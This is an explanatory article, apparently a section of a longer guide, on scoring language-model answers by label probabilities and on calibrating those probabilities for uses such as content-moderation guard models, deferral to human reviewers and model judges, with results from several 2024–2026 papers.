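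He suggests that direct probabilities test something like a model's production of language, while questions test something like its comprehension, and that neither is the true measure. This seems a better reading than treating the probabilities as the model's competence and its answers as mere performance, because then the answers shouldn't be able to beat the probabilities by a wide margin.

The choice of method depends on what the evaluator wants to know:

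- To find out whether a small model, a base model or an early training snapshot has learned something, score the labels.
- To find out what users will read, generate replies with the settings that users get, including reasoning, and count a refusal as a result.
- To find out what a model could reveal about a dangerous subject, do both. A refusal hides knowledge from someone who reads only replies, and a score taken before reasoning misses whatever the model could work out.

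For a large instruction-tuned model with a fixed answer format, letter scores may adequately replace written answers while using less compute. An evaluator can check this by generating a few hundred replies and comparing them with the top-scoring letters.

### Who can get the probabilities

Anyone can compute label scores for a model with public weights. For commercial models, this depends on whether the provider's interface returns the log-probabilities of the labels, and providers have withdrawn this feature before. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped returning the log-probabilities of arbitrary tokens for one of its GPT-3.5 models.

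Papers from 2025 and 2026 report that some model interfaces do not return token probabilities. According to *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark on the morals of fables, OpenAI's interface returned the 20 most probable tokens for GPT-4o, and the option letters were consistently among them. The interfaces for Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 returned no probabilities. *Do Stop Me Now*, published a month later, nevertheless uses the top 20 for both Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Access may have differed between Google's interfaces or changed in the meantime. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (March 2026) reports that token probabilities could not be obtained for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash through the public interfaces it used. Evaluators should check the documentation for the exact model and interface before designing a test around probabilities.

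The probabilities of the top 20 tokens are enough for the letter format but usually not for the answer-text format. To score "Business and Finance", an evaluator needs the probability of "and" after "Business". The interface gives this only if the model writes "Business" or the evaluator can write the start of the reply. Even then, if a token is outside the top 20, the evaluator knows only that its probability is no higher than the twentieth token's.

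### Two procedures in one results table

CompMath-MCQ shows what happens when evaluators can't get the probabilities. It has 1,500 questions on graduate-level mathematics and scientific Python, which university teachers wrote for the benchmark. For the five open models, the team scored the text of each option as a continuation of the question and took the mean log-probability per token. For the three closed models, it listed the options in the prompt, asked for the number of one inside a pair of tags, and counted any reply in another format as wrong. The paper reports all eight accuracies in one table. These are some of them, in percent:

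| Model | Procedure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Written answer | 90.9 |
| GPT-5 | Written answer | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | Mean score | 89.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | Mean score | 87.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Written answer | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mean score | 70.4 |

The team concludes that specialized open models are rapidly catching up with the best closed ones. Qwen3-Coder and Claude are 1.5 points apart, or about 22 questions, and the scoring procedure could easily produce a difference of that size in either direction. The closed models could compare the options before choosing, while the open ones had each option scored separately. Only the closed models could lose points for formatting. On ARC-Challenge, the choice between scoring letters and scoring answer texts changed one Qwen3 model's accuracy by 35 points.

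The team defends likelihood ranking partly by arguing that the order and phrasing of the options can distort generated answers. Under likelihood ranking, order has no effect if the prompt doesn't list the options, but phrasing matters more. For example, one question asks for a stationary point of a function, and its options include "(0,0)" and "no stationary points". The word "points" is easy to guess after "no stationary", which raises the second option's mean score.

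The published results can't show how much any of this matters. Running the five open models with the closed models' prompt as well would score all eight by the same procedure and show how far the two procedures disagree on the open models.

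## Using label probabilities as confidence

Many users of label scoring want the label probabilities as well as the top label. A website may want to block a post only if the probability that it is harmful is above 80%. A hospital may want software to sort the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to a person. A researcher comparing two equally accurate models may prefer the one that gave low probabilities to its wrong answers.

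Companies such as TypeSafe AI (Jev) and OpenAI (the Decisions API) now sell models that return a probability for every option after a single run, without writing any text. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on 87 kinds of decision, such as spotting phishing. Jev got 72.6% right at about five cents per 1,000 requests. Claude Opus 5.5, which reasons first, got 81.1% right at about 70 times the cost of a fast language model.

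Ordinary label scoring can nearly match a product such as Jev. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) used the letter format and took each letter's share of the total probability within the label set as its probability. Without further training, Gemma 4 31B scored 79.6 on the paper's combined measure of accuracy and calibration, against 80.1 for Jev.

### What the shares leave out

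Suppose a model gives the label "safe" a probability of 0.0009 and "unsafe" 0.0001. The share of "safe" in the two labels' total probability is 0.0009 / 0.001, or 90%, although the model put 99.9% of its probability on other text. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would give the same share.

A label's share of the labels' total probability is a conditional probability. If "safe" has a 90% share, the model would write "safe" in 90% of the cases where it writes one of the two labels, which might be only one reply in a thousand. The 90% could still be a good guide to whether the text is safe, but checking this requires comparing the model's scores with correct answers. The labels' total probability is worth recording next to the share.

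### Calibrated confidence

A classifier has calibrated confidence if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Contextual calibration, despite its name, doesn't aim at this.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence, often ten or fifteen of equal width. In each bin $B_m$, the evaluator takes the difference between the accuracy and the average confidence, then averages these differences, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. For $N$ predictions and $M$ bins:

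$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

Here is an invented example with 100 predictions that fall into two bins:

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 70% | 40 | 65% | 24 | 60% | 5 points |
| 90% to 100% | 60 | 95% | 48 | 80% | 15 points |

The ECE is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 15 = 11 points. The classifier is overconfident, because its accuracy is below its confidence in both bins.

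A classifier can have a low ECE and still be useless. One that always prints "safe" with 50% confidence, on a test where half the texts are safe, has an ECE of zero. Evaluators therefore also use measures that depend on how well the classifier tells the classes apart. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between each label's probability and its true value, which is 1 for the right label and 0 for the others. With two labels and a probability of 90% for the chosen one, the score is 0.02 if the choice is right and 1.62 if it is wrong. Negative log-likelihood (NLL), also called cross-entropy, is the negative natural log of the right label's probability, and it penalizes confident errors most heavily. With two labels, the NLL of a wrong prediction is 3.0 at 95% confidence and 9.2 at 99.99%.

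### Summed and mean scores as probabilities

When labels span several tokens, the evaluator has to choose a scoring rule before computing confidence, and that choice can change which model looks better calibrated. In *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule*, Rasmussen and Qin (2026) classified 2,000 sentences from medical abstracts as background, objective, methods, results or conclusions. These class names take three to five tokens. They mainly compared two models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral-7B-Instruct and BioMistral, which was further trained on biomedical articles. They ran each model with two prompts and at three levels of quantization, which means storing a model's weights with fewer bits (here 16, 8 or 4) so that it fits on cheaper hardware.

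They turned the five scores into probabilities with a softmax, once using summed scores and once using mean scores per token. These are averages over the six combinations of prompt and quantization:

| Model | Score | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | Summed | 66.8 | 9.7 | 1.00 |
| BioMistral | Mean | 67.0 | 29.0 | 1.17 |
| Mistral-Instruct | Summed | 68.1 | 23.7 | 1.84 |
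| Mistral-Instruct | Mean | 68.1 | 9.6 | 1.02 |

BioMistral looks much better calibrated than Mistral-Instruct with summed scores, but much worse with mean scores. If each model gets the rule that suits it better, they are about equally well calibrated. The choice of score never changed accuracy by more than 1.4 points, so someone who looked only at accuracy would miss this effect.

Rasmussen and Qin point out that, of the two rules, only a softmax over summed scores gives the labels' shares, which are the model's own distribution over the five strings. In the two-text example, a softmax over mean scores gives "Business and Finance" 92% on the story about interest rates, but no event has that probability under the model.

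Averaging the token scores instead of summing them also flattens the probabilities. Suppose two labels of three tokens each have shares of 90% and 10% under summed scores. Dividing both sums by three reduces the ratio between the shares from 9 to its cube root, 2.08, so the shares become 68% and 32%. This is the same as temperature scaling, the standard fix for overconfidence, which divides every score by a number $T$ before the softmax. A $T$ above 1 lowers the confidence without changing the ranking. People normally fit $T$ on labelled examples, whereas averaging divides by the label's length, which has nothing to do with how overconfident the model is.

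The reversal probably occurs because the two models' summed scores differ in sharpness. The temperature $T$ fitted to those scores was between 2.2 and 4.6 for Mistral-Instruct, close to the label lengths, and between 1.25 and 1.67 for BioMistral. Taking the mean divides the scores by three to five, which happens to be about right for Mistral-Instruct and far too much for BioMistral. After temperature scaling of the summed scores, the average ECE was about 8 points for both models, though on only 200 test sentences. Rasmussen and Qin didn't fit temperatures to the mean scores, and they leave open whether the reversal would persist if they had.

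The absolute numbers are less reliable than the comparison between rules, because a search program had picked the two prompts using 100 examples from the test data, and Mistral-Instruct ran without the chat format it was trained on. The summed score still seems the better starting point for confidence, because it has a definite meaning and a fitted temperature can correct it. But it remains biased against long labels, and every model was worst at recognising "Conclusions", the class with the longest name.

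### Safe or unsafe

Content moderation is probably the most consequential use of label probabilities as confidence. Guard models are language models trained to classify a user's request or a chatbot's reply with a single label, such as "safe" or "unsafe". The software uses the share of probability on "unsafe" as a risk score and blocks the text if the score exceeds a threshold. When each label is one token, its summed and mean scores are the same.

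The scores are still poorly calibrated. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guards on existing benchmarks. The best average ECE was 14.4 points on requests and 11.4 on replies, and for several models most predictions had a confidence above 90%. On requests written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, WildGuard classified very well, with an F1 score of 92.8, but its ECE was 34.9. (F1 combines the share of harmful texts that a guard catches with the share of its flags that are right.)

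Newer guards aren't clearly better. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) measured twelve guards on seven datasets and found average ECEs from 9.5 points for Llama Guard 3 to 25.8 for a small Granite Guardian. Llama Guard 4 had an unremarkable ECE of 12.7, but its NLL was 1.69. Assigning every text a 50% risk gives an NLL of 0.69, so by this measure Llama Guard 4's probabilities were worse than no information. A modest number of near-certain errors could raise the NLL this much while barely changing the ECE.

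Lek and colleagues also tested whether the request affects a guard's score for the reply. They had each guard judge the same harmless reply after a harmless request and after a harmful one. Qwen3Guard called the reply unsafe 42 percentage points more often after the harmful request, and WildGuard 31 points more often. The results hardly changed for two guards that use separate prompts for judging requests and replies. A reply's score can therefore partly reflect the harmfulness of the request.

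### Confidence for deferring to a person

General chat models can do the same job with a multiple-choice prompt. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six of these models on about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful, with option A for flagging the text and B for leaving it. The letters' probability shares had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 12.6 to 36.8 percentage points, and all six models were overconfident. Fitting one temperature per model, between 2.7 and 9.0, reduced the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

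Temperature scaling can't help with choosing which texts to send to a reviewer, because it leaves their order unchanged. What matters there is whether the errors sit among the least confident predictions. Hu removed the least confident half and measured the error rate on the rest, where removing texts at random would change nothing on average:

| Model | Error rate on all texts (%) | On the most confident half (%) |
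|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 13.6 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.3 | 8.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32.2 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.4 | 33.2 |

OLMo 2 had one of the lowest calibration errors of the six, but it missed 54% of the harmful texts, and deferring half of its decisions hardly helped. A deployer would learn more from this table than from the ECE. *Beveridge* (2026), a paper on decision models, instead measures how many decisions the software can make alone while meeting a target accuracy.

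Hu also asked the models to state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. The stated numbers were better calibrated than the letter shares for all six models, but the shares were better at ranking answers by how likely they were to be wrong. The shares are therefore the better basis for deciding which answers to defer, but they need rescaling before anyone reads them as percentages.

Even a good temperature doesn't give calibrated risks on a real website if the share of harmful texts differs from the test's. Half the texts in Hu's test are harmful, and a text with a calibrated risk of 80% there has odds of 4 to 1 of being harmful. If only 2% of a site's posts are harmful and the posts otherwise resemble the test, the odds fall to 4 × 0.02 / 0.98, and the risk is about 7.5%. The validation data needs to have the same share of harmful texts as the site, or the evaluator has to make this adjustment.

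### Swapped letters and moved thresholds

Hu reran four models on three of the benchmarks with the letters swapped, so that B meant flagging. On a set of moral judgments, OLMo 2 wrongly flagged 3% of the acceptable actions and missed 80% of the immoral ones before the swap, and wrongly flagged 73% and missed 2% after it. Its preference for a letter was strong enough to change it from a lax model to a very strict one. Rewording the instructions had smaller but not negligible effects. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's false alarm rate on one set fell from 97% to 49%.

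One precaution is to vary which letter stands for which answer. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) randomizes, for each question, whether A means "true" or "false". For a single decision, the evaluator can average the probability of each answer over both assignments, as with the order of exam options.

Moving the threshold on a guard's risk score may not be a good way to make the guard stricter or more lenient. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) had people grade texts on five levels of severity, then drew the line between safe and unsafe in three places. For each line, they chose every guard's best threshold on separate validation data. On users' requests, Qwen3Guard's F1 still fell from 83.0 with the strictest line to 67.1 with the loosest.

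Some of this drop occurs because the share of unsafe texts in Ding and colleagues' test falls from 50% under the strictest line to 25% under the loosest. A program that flags everything would therefore get an F1 of 66.7 under the strictest line and 40 under the loosest. Llama Guard 3 scored exactly 66.67 under the strictest line, so its best threshold was apparently one that flags every text.

A guard model's score can fail to track severity, probably because the model learns from texts with only two labels. The score then reflects how sure the model is that a text breaks the policy in its training data, so a mild but obvious violation can score as high as a serious one. Ding and colleagues instead trained a model to write a severity score from 0 to 100. With tuned thresholds, it got F1 scores of 84.0, 83.1 and 78.3 under the strictest, middle and loosest standards.

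Software between the model and the user can also change the probabilities. The code that Geuter and colleagues released to run their decision models moves any "yes" probability between 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.199 or 0.801, whichever is nearer. This doesn't change decisions made with a cut-off at 0.5, but a hospital that used the adjusted probabilities to send every case between 0.2 and 0.8 to a doctor would send none.

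### Model judges

Developers often use a language model as a judge that picks the better of two answers, and some take the probability of the token "A" as the judge's confidence in the first answer. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared this probability with the actual winners on 490 pairs. The first answer won 31% of the time when the probability was below 20% (3% on average), and only 36% of the time when it was between 60% and 80%.

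The average gap between the token probability and the rate at which A won was 27 points. When the judge wrote down a probability instead, the gap was 12. Both averages weight every confidence bin equally, however few pairs it holds, so a sparsely filled bin may account for much of the difference. The paper recommends asking for a stated probability when a system has to decide which comparisons to pass on. In Hu's results on moderation, token probabilities were worse calibrated than stated ones but better at picking out the errors, which suggests checking that choice on the task at hand.
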